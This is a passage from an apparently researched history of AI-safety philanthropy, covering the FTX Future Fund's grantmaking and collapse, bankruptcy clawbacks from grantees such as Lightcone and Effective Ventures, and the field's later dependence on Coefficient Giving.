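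The Centre for Effective Altruism has a community health team that handles complaints and can keep people out of the centre's events. The team wrote on the movement's forum that TIME's article did not accurately convey how the team responds to misconduct. CFAR, the rationality charity, had published an account in 2018 of its mistakes in handling complaints about a man in its community. Future Perfect's *Why effective altruism struggles on sexual misconduct* (2023), by a journalist who considers herself part of the movement, called the stories horrifying and asked what would have to change to prevent more of them.

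People in a small community may hesitate to complain about a manager partly because they could lose more than a job. Someone with an ordinary job who complains may lose it, but her home and friends have no connection to the manager, and she can apply to another firm. In a small community, the manager may be a friend of her landlord, his housemate may advise the main funder, and her own friends may work for organisations that the funder supports. She can't know in advance whether anyone will retaliate. She may also fear that a scandal would damage work that she believes could save everyone's life, including her own.

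The same mechanism affects complaints unrelated to sex. An employee who thinks a charity's research is poor, or its director is wasting money, may have to complain to the director's friends. An applicant who has annoyed a grantmaker in an online argument can't tell whether the next rejection is related. So people keep quiet, and the funder hears mostly good news. This distorts funding even if every grantmaker is honest, because their information is incomplete.

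Some remedies cost little. A funder can give grantees' staff a way to report problems to someone outside the community who has no friends in it and no say over grants. An employer can avoid housing its staff. Having more than one large funder also helps, if they do not all rely on the same few people for references.

### How to tell favouritism from expertise

Funders have good reason to rely on people they know. In the 2016 review of MIRI, a rule excluding everyone with ties would have removed Christiano and left the decision to people who understood the subject less well.

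Trust also saves time. A grantmaker who has worked with someone for years knows whether that person finishes projects and admits mistakes, things a written application won't reveal. If SFF's advisers had thoroughly investigated even the applicants they knew, they would probably have made fewer grants or made them later, and some good projects might have closed in the meantime.

The early grants don't suggest simple favouritism. Open Philanthropy employed MIRI's former director, yet it publicly criticised MIRI's research and at first gave MIRI much less than it had considered giving. It also ended its support for CFAR, though people at the two organisations had many friends in common. The OpenAI grant is harder to defend on this point because it involved the closest ties and the least outside checking.

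Comparing the results of grants to friends with the results of grants to strangers seems an obvious test, but the averages can mislead. Suppose a funder makes 100 grants, half of them to people with personal ties to its staff. Reviewers who don't know about the ties have sorted the applications into strong and borderline ones, and other outsiders judge years later which projects succeeded:

| | Applicants with ties | Strangers |
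|---|---|---|
| Strong applications | 24 of 40 succeeded (60%) | 6 of 10 succeeded (60%) |
| Borderline applications | 1 of 10 succeeded (10%) | 12 of 40 succeeded (30%) |
| All grants | 25 of 50 succeeded (50%) | 18 of 50 succeeded (36%) |

Applicants with ties did better overall, but only because more of them had strong applications, so the overall result is not evidence of the staff's expertise. Among borderline cases, they did much worse than strangers, so the funder seems to have accepted weak projects from friends that it would have rejected from anyone else. It could have achieved more by giving some of that money to strangers. If friends with borderline applications had succeeded more often than strangers with borderline applications, this would have suggested that the staff knew something useful that the reviewers could not see.

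With numbers this small, one success in ten could be bad luck, and people would disagree about what counts as success in alignment research. The funder would also have to track the applicants it rejected. If the strangers it rejected often found money elsewhere and did well, while it rejected few friends or the friends it rejected did badly, that would suggest favouritism even if every grant it made looked reasonable.

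Another test is what happens when a grantmaker moves to a new funder, as Beckstead did. The groups closest to them may lose money at the old funder and gain it at the new one. If the old funder keeps supporting those groups at the same level, somebody else there probably believes in their work too. This evidence is weaker when the successor comes from the same circle, so a few assessors from outside it would be valuable even if they understood the work less. Funders already have most of the records needed for these tests, but they publish very little about the applicants they reject.

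## The FTX Future Fund and its collapse, 2021 to 2022

The FTX Future Fund made grants for less than nine months, from late February to November 2022. By June its grants and investments totaled about $132 million, three times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended from 2019 through 2022. Nearly all of this money depended on Sam Bankman-Fried and the cryptocurrency businesses he had founded.

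Bankman-Fried was studying physics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and thinking of working for an animal welfare group when he heard the philosopher William MacAskill speak about choosing a career. According to the EA Forum, the effective altruists' main discussion site, he was persuaded that he should earn to give, which means taking a highly paid job in order to donate much of the income. By working in finance, he could pay for several charity employees about as good as he would have been, instead of becoming one himself.

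Sam Bankman-Fried joined the trading firm Jane Street and gave away about half his salary, mostly to animal causes. He founded the trading firm Alameda Research in 2017 and FTX in 2019. Alameda at first required all employees to donate at least half their salaries, according to the forum's entry on his career.

Bankman-Fried also thought donors should take much bigger risks than other people. A second billion dollars hardly improves the life of someone who already has one, but it can do nearly as much good as the first if he gives both away. In March 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked him on a podcast about a game with a 51% chance of doubling the world and a 49% chance of destroying it. Bankman-Fried was willing to play repeatedly. Each round raises the expected value by 2%, so ten rounds raise it by about 22%. But the chance that the world survives all ten is 0.51¹⁰, or about one in 840.

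This argument is weak for a field as small as AI risk. The first $10 million a year pays for the best projects, while the tenth $10 million may go to projects barely worth funding, so risking all the money for a chance to double it is a bad bet. Grantees also have to pay salaries next month, however well their donor's gambles would turn out on average.

### The launch and the ways to get a grant

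The Future Fund planned to give away at least $100 million in 2022 and said it could spend up to $1 billion. The launch announcement listed Nick Beckstead as chief executive and MacAskill, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Ketan Ramakrishnan as the other team members. Three of Bankman-Fried's colleagues, Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh, were also major donors. They all worked at FTX or Alameda, so having four donors would not protect the fund if the businesses failed.

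The fund was openly longtermist. Blockworks' *FTX Launches Philanthropic Fund With Plans To Deploy at Least $100M* quotes Bankman-Fried contrasting the billions of people alive today with the trillions who could live well in future. Many people welcomed the money. Marginal Revolution, the blog Cowen writes with another economist, shared the call for applications in *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022) and congratulated Aschenbrenner, who had won one of Cowen's grants.

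Anyone could apply to the open call, which lasted three weeks. The fund received more than 1,700 applications, decided on a large majority of them within about two weeks, and accepted 4%. The staff had hoped to attract technology founders from outside the movement, but most of the applications that interested them came from effective altruists or people already working in the fund's areas. One reader of the fund's June 2022 update suggested that three weeks was too short for an outsider with a full-time job to develop a good proposal.

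The staff preferred regranting to the fund's other ways of making grants. They gave more than 100 people budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars, and set aside over $100 million for a six-month trial. Another 50 or more people could recommend grants but had no budget. Regrantors found their own projects, and the fund usually approved or rejected a proposal within 72 hours. One regrantor read a law student's paper on biological weapons and recommended a grant. The fund approved it within 24 hours, in time for the student to turn down a law firm.

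The fund checked each proposal for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the community. With so many people choosing grants independently, one of them might fund a harmful project that the others would have rejected, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. This risk was greater than among SFF's six advisers, but the Future Fund's staff could veto a harmful grant.

Regrantors also had some reason to spend quickly. FTX Future Fund's *The Future Fund's Regranting Program* (2022) explains that they lost any budget left unused after six months, and that their pay depended on both the volume of their grants and their quality, which takes years to judge. Even so, more than half of the regrantors had made no grants by June. The fund's staff thought they would probably have been happy to make about 80% of the regrants, by value, even without deferring to the regrantors.

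The fund's staff also chose some grants themselves, and these took more than half of the money:

| Channel | Grants and investments | Total | Classed as AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | $31 million | 60, worth $11 million |
| Open call | 69 | $26 million | 15, worth $5 million |
| Staff choices | 25 | $73 million | 1, worth $5 million |
| All (sums are rounded) | 262 | $132 million | 76, worth $20 million |

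AI received about 15% of the money, less than biosecurity ($30 million) or effective altruism ($34 million). More than half of the AI money came through regrantors. Their grants included $5 million to Ought, which was building a research assistant from a language model, and up to $490,000 for a summer programme that taught machine learning and AI safety to up to 100 students. The mathematician Lionel Levine received $1.5 million for alignment research at Cornell through the open call.

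AI-risk organisations gained more than the Future Fund's grant categories show, because some of the money labelled "effective altruism" also helped them. The fund's staff gave Lightcone $2 million for work that included running LessWrong and office space, and gave the Centre for Effective Altruism about $14 million, partly for conferences and student groups that led some people into AI work.

In September 2022 the fund offered prizes of between $15,000 and $1.5 million for work that informed its basic assumptions about the future of AI, or that a panel of skilled forecasters found informative. A critic could win a prize by showing that the fund was wrong about AI risk, which partly answered the complaint that funders only reward agreement.

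### The investment in Anthropic

By far the largest sum that FTX put into AI was an investment in Anthropic. The New York Times' *How the Collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried’s Crypto Empire Has Disrupted A.I* (2022) put Bankman-Fried and his colleagues' spending on the dangers of AI at more than $530 million. *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, a newsletter's summary of that count, says the money had gone or been promised to over 70 recipients, including $500 million for Anthropic. *Why Sam Bankman-Fried’s FTX debacle is roiling A.I. research* (Kahn, 2022) reported that Bankman-Fried led a $580 million funding round for the company.

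FTX received shares in Anthropic for that $500 million, so the money was an investment rather than a donation. FTX's bankruptcy estate later agreed to sell most of the shares for $884 million (Sigalos, 2024, *FTX estate selling majority stake in AI startup Anthropic for $884 million*). Anthropic was building powerful AI models as well as studying how to make them safe. Someone who thinks that building such models increases the danger would not count the whole investment as spending on safety, and might count part of it as harm.

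Without Anthropic, the total is about $30 million, as much as Open Philanthropy's single grant to OpenAI in 2017, though the Future Fund spread it over dozens of projects and in a far shorter time. So the fund changed the field partly through what people expected it to give later. The field had been receiving tens of millions of dollars a year, and now it had a donor who talked of giving up to $1 billion a year, even if much of that would go to other causes.

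Kahn reported that the fund had pledged $160 million by the time it collapsed. The larger figure in Gamboa (2022), $190 million, is what the FTX Foundation and related nonprofits said they had donated to all causes.

### What plentiful money changed

The fund encouraged applicants to think big. Its application form asked how much money a year a project could productively use "at maximum scale", and some applicants asked for tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars. The staff said they had instead wanted projects that start small and can grow enormously once they show results. But an applicant asked that question will naturally give a large number, much as SFF's curves rewarded groups that could make a case for more money.

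Pay also rose, and the fund listed increased compensation among the ways it might draw professionals and academics into its areas. Higher pay can be good value if it attracts someone who would otherwise work at an AI company. But it also raises the income an organisation needs to survive, and salaries are much harder to cut than to raise.

Property was the most visible sign of the new wealth. FTX paid for effective altruists to travel to the Bahamas, where it was based, and to live and work there. Effective Ventures, the parent charity of the Centre for Effective Altruism and several other projects, bought a manor house near Oxford for about £15 million to hold conferences. Open Philanthropy, not FTX, paid for the house, but an expensive building looks more reasonable when people expect hundreds of millions of dollars a year in further funding.

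Some effective altruists were uneasy about the free spending. In April 2022, George Rosenfeld argued on the movement's forum that it would make the movement look bad and damage its thinking, since people might join the movement or agree with its views for the money. The next month, MacAskill wrote that waste and extravagance were real dangers, but that failing to spend the money well would also lead to deaths.

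Readers of the fund's announcements saw other risks. One thought a small team judging many short proposals quickly would favour famous applicants and elite institutions. Others argued about whether the fund should name its regrantors, whose identities it mostly kept private. Supporters of secrecy said applicants would flatter known regrantors or write proposals to suit their tastes. One of them acknowledged that secrecy also made favouritism more likely, but said the open call had offset this by giving strangers a way in. By June the fund had no plans for another open call in the following few months.

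These warnings were about how the fund spent its money, and very few people asked where the money came from. The fund had paid for a $100,000 contest for criticism of effective altruism, and one entrant, writing as Sven Rone, argued that depending on very rich donors such as Bankman-Fried gave the movement a reason to adopt views that suited those donors. In an April 2022 interview, Bankman-Fried explained how some cryptocurrency schemes attract money, and the Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine told him that he seemed to be describing a Ponzi business, in which early investors profit from the money of later ones. The Future Fund kept making grants after the interview became public.

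A staff member at the University of California, Irvine, wrote under the launch announcement that the university could not confirm the FTX Foundation's status as a tax-exempt charity, which state law and the university's own policy required it to do. Several other institutions asked for similar details. A missing document is not a sign of fraud, but these administrators were checking the donor, while most of the discussion was about how donors should check applicants.

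### The collapse in November 2022

On 2 November the news site CoinDesk reported that much of Alameda's wealth consisted of a token that FTX had created itself. As with Vitalik Buterin's Shiba Inu tokens, Alameda could not have sold more than a small part of its holding without crashing the price. The head of Binance, a larger exchange, then announced that his company would sell its own holding, and FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their money.

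An exchange that keeps its customers' deposits can survive a rush like this, but FTX had passed billions of dollars of its customers' money to Alameda. On 8 November, Binance signed a letter of intent to buy FTX (Ryan, *The (Swift) Rise and Fall of the FTX Empire*). It withdrew the next day, and FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. FTX's new chief executive, John Ray III, who had handled the bankruptcy of the energy company Enron, said he had never seen "such a complete failure of corporate controls". A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud, and he is serving a 25-year prison sentence.

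The Future Fund's team resigned on the day of the bankruptcy, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of a Reuters report (ABI, 2023). They said they had fundamental questions about the legitimacy of the business that had funded them and expected that the fund would not keep many of its funding promises. At least 20 researchers at top universities had won grants of more than $100,000 each. Some were still waiting for money, while others were trying to return theirs before a court could order them to.

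Beckstead added a note to FTX Future Fund's *Announcing the Future Fund’s AI Worldview Prize*, saying that the fund was very unlikely to pay the prizes and advising entrants to save their work for a contest by Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy (2023) offered a total of $225,000 for six winners, less than a sixth of the Future Fund's largest single prize.

A promised grant can do more harm than a rejection if the recipient hires staff on the strength of it and the donor then fails. Suppose a group with $100,000 in the bank wins $600,000 over two years, receives the first $150,000, and hires three people who cost $300,000 a year between them. If the donor then fails, the group has money for at most ten months, and less if a court makes it return the $150,000. If the donor had rejected the application, the group would still have had its $100,000 and no new staff to dismiss.

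### What leading effective altruists knew

In March 2023, TIME reported that early employees of Alameda had warned leading effective altruists about Bankman-Fried years earlier. A group had fallen out with him in 2018 over how he ran the firm, and many left, including his co-founder, Tara Mac Aulay. They accused him of dishonesty, of ignoring standard business practices and of inappropriate relationships with staff. According to TIME, MacAskill, Beckstead and Holden Karnofsky had all heard at least some of these concerns by 2019.

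None of the former Alameda employees told TIME that they had foreseen a fraud on this scale, and FTX did not yet exist when they left. People who fall out with a business partner often call him dishonest, and Bankman-Fried's success over the next few years made it easier to believe that he had been right. MacAskill later said that he had not suspected fraud.

A funder can have good reason to keep its distance from someone without suspecting him of a crime. The complaint that Bankman-Fried ignored ordinary business controls was specific, and it turned out to be right. People could also have checked it, for example by asking who sat on FTX's board and whether anyone independent could see how it handled its customers' money. By joining his fund in 2022, MacAskill and Beckstead signaled to other people that he was trustworthy.

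Effective Ventures, where both men were trustees, hired the law firm Mintz to investigate. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents. In December 2023 Effective Ventures announced that Mintz had found no evidence that anyone there knew about the fraud. This is good evidence about what people at Effective Ventures knew, but it does not cover people at other organisations or settle whether the trustees should have asked more questions. Effective Ventures did not publish the full report, so outsiders cannot see how Mintz treated the warnings from 2018.

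One defence of the movement's leaders is that professional investors missed the fraud too. Sequoia Capital, a leading venture capital firm, lost more than $200 million on FTX, even though it had far more reason and opportunity than a charity to examine the exchange's accounts. This makes it less likely that a charity would have found the missing money. However, Sequoia spread its money over many companies and expected some to fail, whereas the reputation of the movement's leaders depended much more on one donor.

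Kahn also reported that some people were asking whether effective altruism had encouraged the fraud, and whether Bankman-Fried had used its reasoning to excuse what he did. MacAskill replied that anyone who had committed such a fraud had "entirely abandoned" the movement's principles, and pointed to earlier passages where he and Toby Ord warned against doing harm for a greater good. Kahn observed that those passages rested partly on the argument that harmful acts would damage the movement's reputation, which is less likely to deter someone who expects not to be caught.

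Cowen made a different criticism soon after the collapse. He pointed out that hardly anyone at the Future Fund had seen the danger to the fund itself, although they studied existential risk and were as close to it as anyone could be. This is a fair point about their judgement of people and institutions, but misjudging a donor doesn't mean they were wrong about AI.

Cryptocurrency exchanges had often failed before FTX, through theft, bad management or falling prices, so grantees had reason to protect themselves even if they did not suspect a crime. If a donor has a 10% chance of failing each year, its chance of surviving three years is 0.9³, or about 73%. A group that relies on such a donor would do well to keep some money in reserve and hire more slowly than its promised grants allow.

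## Repaying the FTX money and filling the gap, 2022 to 2025

When FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, its grantees lost the money it had promised them. They also learned they might have to return what they had already received, and many had spent most of it. University research projects alone had received more than $13 million, according to ABI.

### When a charity has to repay a gift

If a company gives money away shortly before it fails, less is left for its creditors. Most of FTX's creditors were customers who had kept deposits on the exchange. American law allows the bankruptcy estate, which collects the failed company's assets for its creditors, to recover some payments through clawback, even if the recipients did nothing wrong.

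Federal law lets a bankrupt company's estate recover some payments made in the two years before the bankruptcy filing. The estate can recover a payment if the company made it intending to hinder, delay or defraud its creditors. It can also recover a payment without proving bad intent if the company received less than "reasonably equivalent value" in return and was in financial trouble, usually because its debts exceeded its assets. State law often reaches back four years. The Future Fund made all its grants in the nine months before the bankruptcy, so they fell within both periods.

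Gifts are easy to challenge under the rule about equivalent value. FTX got nothing it could sell in return for a grant to study AI alignment, even if the research was useful to humanity. Under the rule about intent, only the donor's state of mind counts, and Bankman-Fried's conviction for fraud in November 2023 made his intent easier to prove.

Charities have some defences. A group that had sold FTX something, such as a research report, could keep its fee up to the value of the work if it had acted in good faith. Employees paid from a grant are usually safe too, because they earned their wages and knew nothing of the fraud. In 1998, after bankruptcy trustees had sued churches for their members' tithes, Congress protected ordinary donations to charity, generally up to 15% of the donor's income for the year. But this protects only gifts from people, not companies, and it does not apply if the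 donor intended to defraud creditors. A grantee could also argue that FTX was still solvent when it made the grant, but that would not defeat a claim based on intent to defraud.

The estate can claim money that a charity has already spent, although the spending affects how much it can collect. For example, if a charity received $1 million from FTX in March 2022 and had spent $700,000 of it by November, the estate can claim the full $1 million. If the charity has only the remaining $300,000 and another $400,000 from other donors, it can't pay in full, so both sides have to consider the likely result of a lawsuit.

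Say the charity would spend $150,000 on lawyers and have an 80% chance of losing. If it lost, the estate would take the $550,000 it had left and the charity would close. On average, going to court would cost the charity $590,000 (its legal fees plus 80% of $550,000). The estate would collect $440,000 on average, or $340,000 after paying its own lawyers $100,000. Any settlement between $340,000 and $590,000 would therefore be better for both sides. If they agreed on $450,000, the charity would hand over the unspent $300,000 and $150,000 that other donors had given it for its work.

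The estate had two years from the bankruptcy filing, until 11 November 2024, to bring new claims, and it was still filing suits in the last days before the deadline. The US Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware's *Memorandum Order on Motion to Dismiss* describes one such suit, over more than $30 million that FTX had paid under business agreements.

The deadline did not end the cases that the estate had already brought. Perera (2025), in *FTX Trust Fights To Claw Back $650K Charity Donation*, reported that in November 2025 the trust that took over the estate's claims was still trying to recover a $650,000 donation. Another suit, against the nonprofit Goodly Labs, was still open on 27 February 2026, when the US Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware issued its *Memorandum Order Regarding Defendants Motion to Dismiss the Complaint* (2026).

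### What the grantees repaid

The Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI, said after the bankruptcy that it would return its $1.25 million grant because it believed the money belonged morally, if not legally, to FTX's customers or creditors. BERI, the charity that had once distributed Jaan Tallinn's gifts, returned its FTX funds through a settlement. It shared the news on the EA Forum because many readers had also received money from FTX and might face claims.

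Effective Ventures made by far the largest known repayment. According to its *EV updates FTX settlement and the future of EV*, its British and American branches paid the estate $26,786,503, exactly what they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The British branch paid about $4.2 million, according to a Charity Commission figure cited in the discussion under *habryka's quick takes*, so the American branch must have paid about $22.5 million.

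One participant in that discussion thought the American branch had probably concluded that it had no defence for keeping the 2022 gifts. He suggested that, in return for full payment, the estate had dropped any claims to gifts from 2018 and 2019, which would have been harder to win. If that is right, the repayment was sensible legally as well as morally. Effective Ventures had other reasons to settle. Protos' *FTX-funded charity Effective Ventures agrees to return donations* notes that the Charity Commission was investigating it at the time, and it could hardly ask donors for new gifts if the estate might take them.

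In October 2023 the estate asked the court to help it get records from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco that had received $6.5 million from FTX in 2022. The estate said the centre had refused to provide them voluntarily. The estate could use the records to decide whether to sue, but the request did not establish that the centre owed anything.

| Recipient | FTX money at issue | Outcome |
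|---|---|---|
| Alignment Research Center | $1.25 million | Promised to return all of it |
| BERI | Its FTX funds | Returned them through a settlement |
| Effective Ventures | $26.8 million | Paid an equal sum |
| Center for AI Safety | $6.5 million | Estate sought records in 2023; outcome unclear |
| CFAR and Lightcone | $4.9 million | Estate sued in 2024; settled for $1.7 million |

The estate also pursued political donations. Wittenberg (2025) reported in *FTX Ends 6 Suits Over Political Donations In Ch. 11* that the estate had agreed to drop cases against six political organisations over roughly $28.75 million.

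### The suit against CFAR and Lightcone

FTX and four related companies sued the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) on 13 May 2024, according to PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024). CFAR was a defendant because it was Lightcone's fiscal sponsor and legally housed the project. The plaintiffs also sued two Lightcone companies, one of which owned the Rose Garden Inn, a former hotel in Berkeley that Lightcone had bought for $16.5 million and turned into a conference venue called Lighthaven.

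The estate's complaint lists a $2 million grant from FTX in March 2022 and another 14 transfers, worth $2.9 million, up to October, according to Protos' *FTX chasing $5M spent on ‘right-wing’ conference venue*. FTX also put up a $1 million deposit on the hotel, which the estate described as a loan that nobody had repaid. Lightcone's head, Oliver Habryka, put the grants at around $4 million without the deposit, so it was probably part of the $4.9 million total, although Protos treats it as extra. The estate also complained that CFAR had ignored it for months in 2023 and replied only after the estate went to court for information.

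Habryka answered that by the time FTX failed, Lightcone had spent nearly all the grant money on what FTX had wanted to support, mostly Lightcone's Berkeley offices, LessWrong and a forum for alignment research. He said the deposit had never belonged to Lightcone. A title company was holding it and was due to return it to FTX after the hotel sale closed on 4 November 2022, a week before the bankruptcy, but could not reach anyone at FTX. Lightcone had offered to settle for about $700,000, and the estate had rejected the offer without a counter-offer.

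Habryka admitted that he had not answered some of the estate's messages. He had spent months choosing a lawyer, and nearly every lawyer he interviewed had advised him to wait. He later thought this advice was a mistake. It may have made legal sense, because anything he wrote could have helped the estate's case, but it also let the estate portray the charity, which had little money, as evasive.

Lightcone Infrastructure told donors in a fundraising appeal that it had settled the case for $1.7 million, about 35% of the sum in the complaint, and had spent 15% of what FTX had given it on legal fees. On Habryka's figure of $4 million for the FTX money, the fees would be about $600,000. Habryka also spent much of his time in the year before the appeal on the case.

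Tallinn and the parent organisation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) provided the $1.7 million as an advance on future donations. When SFF recommends that Tallinn make a grant to Lightcone, he expects to pay only half until he has withheld a total of $1.29 million, which would take almost $2.6 million in recommended grants. Tallinn may also have had a financial interest in keeping Lightcone out of bankruptcy, because the estate alleged that a company he owned had lent $20 million for the hotel purchase.

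### Whether to return money the law let them keep

Clawback law does not settle whether a grantee ought to return the money. Some grants were too small to be worth a lawsuit. Once the deadline for suing had passed, a grantee was generally safe unless the estate had already sued it or it had agreed to extend the deadline. People who still thought the money belonged to FTX's customers then had to decide what to do without legal pressure.

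The case for returning unspent money is strong. Someone who discovers that a present was stolen should give it back if they still have it, even if they accepted it innocently. A charity that returns the money gives up the work it had planned, but it was never entitled to do that work with customers' deposits.

What a charity should do about money it has already spent is a harder question, because it would have to repay with someone else's gift. A person who donates $100,000 for alignment research in 2023 does not expect it to go to the customers of a cryptocurrency exchange. Effective Ventures avoided this problem by using only money from FTX and from donors who knew about the settlement and supported it. Habryka asked Open Philanthropy and SFF for money to repay FTX's creditors. Open Philanthropy refused, and SFF gave Lightcone barely enough to cover its existing debts.

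A charity that has spent its grant may still be better off because of it. If it spent $700,000 from FTX on research, and would otherwise have spent $200,000 of its own money on the same research, the grant saved it $200,000. It could fairly return that sum along with any unspent grant money, without asking new donors to pay for the rest. One participant in a forum discussion about Lightcone went further, arguing that the charity had at least got some of the work it wanted, while FTX's customers had got nothing from the transaction.

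Some people also thought that returning the money was good strategy. A reader of BERI's announcement praised its decision on both ethical and strategic grounds. Charities close to effective altruism had an obvious interest in showing that they would not profit from the fraud. This reason is stronger for a group with other funders than for one that would have to close if it returned the money, because a closed charity can't benefit from a good reputation.

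### How large the gap was

The loss of FTX money was one of several causes of the funding shortages after November 2022. It was serious for grantees, some of whom had hired staff or turned down other jobs because of FTX's promises. In response, Open Philanthropy invited applications from grantees who had lost FTX money, SFF promoted its speculation grants as a quick source of funds, and Nonlinear, a small organisation that supports AI safety projects, offered small grants to people who could not pay their bills.

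Dustin Moskovitz had become much poorer before FTX failed. Most of his fortune was in Facebook's parent company, Meta, whose shares fell 64% in 2022. Shares in Asana, a software company he had co-founded, fell even further. As FTX was collapsing, Holden Karnofsky announced that Open Philanthropy would pause most new commitments on long-term risks, including AI, while it worked out how much to raise its bar for grants. Open Philanthropy would probably have had to become more selective even if FTX had survived. But Meta's shares almost tripled in 2023, so their fall in 2022 is a poor explanation for a shortage that lasted much longer.

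The number of people asking for money was also growing quickly. By one estimate, there were about 20 full-time technical AI safety researchers in 2016 and 300 in September 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks after FTX's bankruptcy, which got many more people interested in the subject. Lightspeed Grants, a funding programme that Lightcone started in 2023 with Tallinn's money, had about $5 million to give away and received around 600 applications. In September 2023, a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund estimated that the fund was short by $450,000 a month.

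An increase in good applications can make grants as hard to get as a cut in funding can. A fund with $10 million that receives 100 good applications for $200,000 each can accept 50 of them. If it loses a third of its money, it can accept only 33, or about a third of the applications. If it keeps all its money but receives 150 good applications, it can still accept only 50, which is also a third of the applications.

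Sometimes funders were short of grantmakers rather than money. Open Philanthropy planned to increase its total giving in 2023 from $650 million to $700 million, but in September of that year Ajeya Cotra said that all of its teams working on AI were badly understaffed. She was the only person there who worked mainly on technical AI safety grants, so a reasonable proposal could go unfunded because nobody had time to read it.

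Stephen McAleese, who compiles figures on AI safety funding, estimated in July 2023 that the major effective altruist funders would give the field about 30% less that year than in 2022. Others who looked at his numbers thought he had underestimated Open Philanthropy's giving. Either way, the total soon recovered. SFF's yearly giving roughly doubled after 2022, and the increase was at least three quarters of what the Future Fund had put into AI by June 2022. The lasting losses were the much larger sum that people had expected FTX to give later and a second very large donor who might have made the field less dependent on Good Ventures.

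Lightcone shows how these causes could combine. In *Lightcone Infrastructure/LessWrong is looking for funding* (June 2023), Habryka asked for between $3 million and $6 million and said that money had been tight since FTX's collapse. Two people who read a draft were confused because Lightcone, which had little money of its own, had just announced that it would be giving money away. In 2023 it cut its spending from $8 million a year to $3 million, and it got through the year partly because Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb gave $1 million each.

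Lightcone Infrastructure later estimated that, compared with 2022, two thirds of its funders had dropped out and that another sixth of the money would go towards the settlement. Besides FTX, the funders it had lost included Good Ventures, which had decided to stop supporting it for reasons unrelated to the bankruptcy estate. In December 2025, Lightcone warned that it would probably close and start selling Lighthaven if it could not raise at least $1.4 million.

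### The Anthropic shares and what creditors received

The estate recovered far more from FTX's $500 million investment in Anthropic than from these charities. The shares had become much more valuable by early 2024, when the estate asked the court for permission to sell them. ABI reports that Amazon said in September 2023 it would invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, and Google agreed the following month to invest up to $2 billion.

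In March 2024 the FTX estate agreed to sell about two thirds of its Anthropic shares for $884 million. The largest buyer was a company owned by Abu Dhabi's state investment fund, and another was Jane Street, where Bankman-Fried had once worked. The estate sold the rest later that spring for about $452 million, bringing the total to about $1.34 billion, a profit of more than $800 million. By comparison, the Alignment Research Center, Effective Ventures and Lightcone had together promised or paid back about $30 million. Anthropic's value has since risen many times over, so the estate sold early, but its job was to turn FTX's assets into cash for creditors, many of whom had already waited more than a year.

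On 7 October 2024 a judge said he would approve a plan to repay FTX's customers in full, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Clear to Repay Customers as Firms Seek Slice of $1 Billion* (2024). Shareholders might also get part of $1 billion in seized assets. Ross's *The FTX saga is finally coming to an end* reported that 98% of non-government creditors were to receive at least 118% of their claims in cash. The first payments to customers went out in February 2025.

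The plan valued those claims at the prices of November 2022, when cryptocurrency prices were low. A customer with one bitcoin on the exchange had a claim of about $16,900, so 118% came to about $19,900. That covered everything the court said FTX owed the customer, plus interest, but it was only about a third of the price of a bitcoin when the judge approved the plan, which was about $62,000.

The estate's later recovery complicates the moral argument for returning grants. When the Alignment Research Center decided to return its money, customers looked likely to lose much of what they had deposited. By May 2024, when the estate sued Lightcone, it expected to pay most creditors more than the full value of their claims. Money from later settlements therefore helped to pay interest, or to compensate customers for part of the rise in cryptocurrency prices they had missed. Some of it went to investment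 funds instead, because many customers had sold them their claims soon after the collapse, some for little more than a tenth of face value.

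## Dependence on one foundation, 2023 to 2026

After FTX failed, the field had no other donor as large as Good Ventures. A list of funders from July 2026 shows how much of the money still came through one grantmaker. Its figures, in millions of dollars, add up like this:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
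| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | 35 | 30 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 20 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 10 | 10 |
| Manifund | 6 | 6 |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 4 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 554 | 1,793 |
| Coefficient Giving's share | 72% | 56% |

The list has only one figure each for the Long-Term Future Fund and the Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools several donors' money for urgent grants, so the table uses each fund's figure for both years. Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit that makes grants and investments.

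The shares are rough. Some money is counted twice because Coefficient Giving supports BlueDot. Dustin Moskovitz also gives to Lightcone Commons, so the share that depends on him is a little higher than the table shows. But the list leaves out governments, universities, AI companies' own safety teams and people who give directly to charities.

The fall in Coefficient Giving's share from 72% to 56% depends mostly on two forecasts. The compiler later cut Longview's extrapolated figure to $200 million. The OpenAI Foundation's figure is a guess based on $130 million in announced grants. With $200 million for Longview and nothing for the OpenAI Foundation, Coefficient Giving's 2026 share would be 72% again.

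The foundation's share in earlier years is also unclear, though all the estimates here are above half. One independent count for 2024 attributed $63.6 million of $111.2 million, or 57%, to Open Philanthropy. The foundation, since renamed Coefficient Giving, now reports $168 million for that year, including security and fieldbuilding. Using that figure in the same count raises its share to 78%.

### What dependence can do to a field

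The most obvious danger is that a funder suddenly withdraws. A donor may lose money, change his mind or quarrel with his advisers, and a good charity can then lose its grant. When a field has many funders, some will usually be growing while others shrink, but if one funder is very large, the others may be too small to replace what it cuts. If Coefficient Giving cut its expected 2026 giving by a tenth, the seven smallest funders in the table would have to more than double theirs to make up the difference.

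Dependence on a funder can also discourage a charity from criticising it, even if the funder never punishes anyone. Suppose a charity thinks that criticising a funder carries a 5% risk of losing its grant. If the grant provides a fifth of the charity's budget, the expected loss is 1% of the budget, and the charity would probably survive losing the grant. If the grant provides four fifths, the expected loss is 4%, and losing the grant would mean closure.

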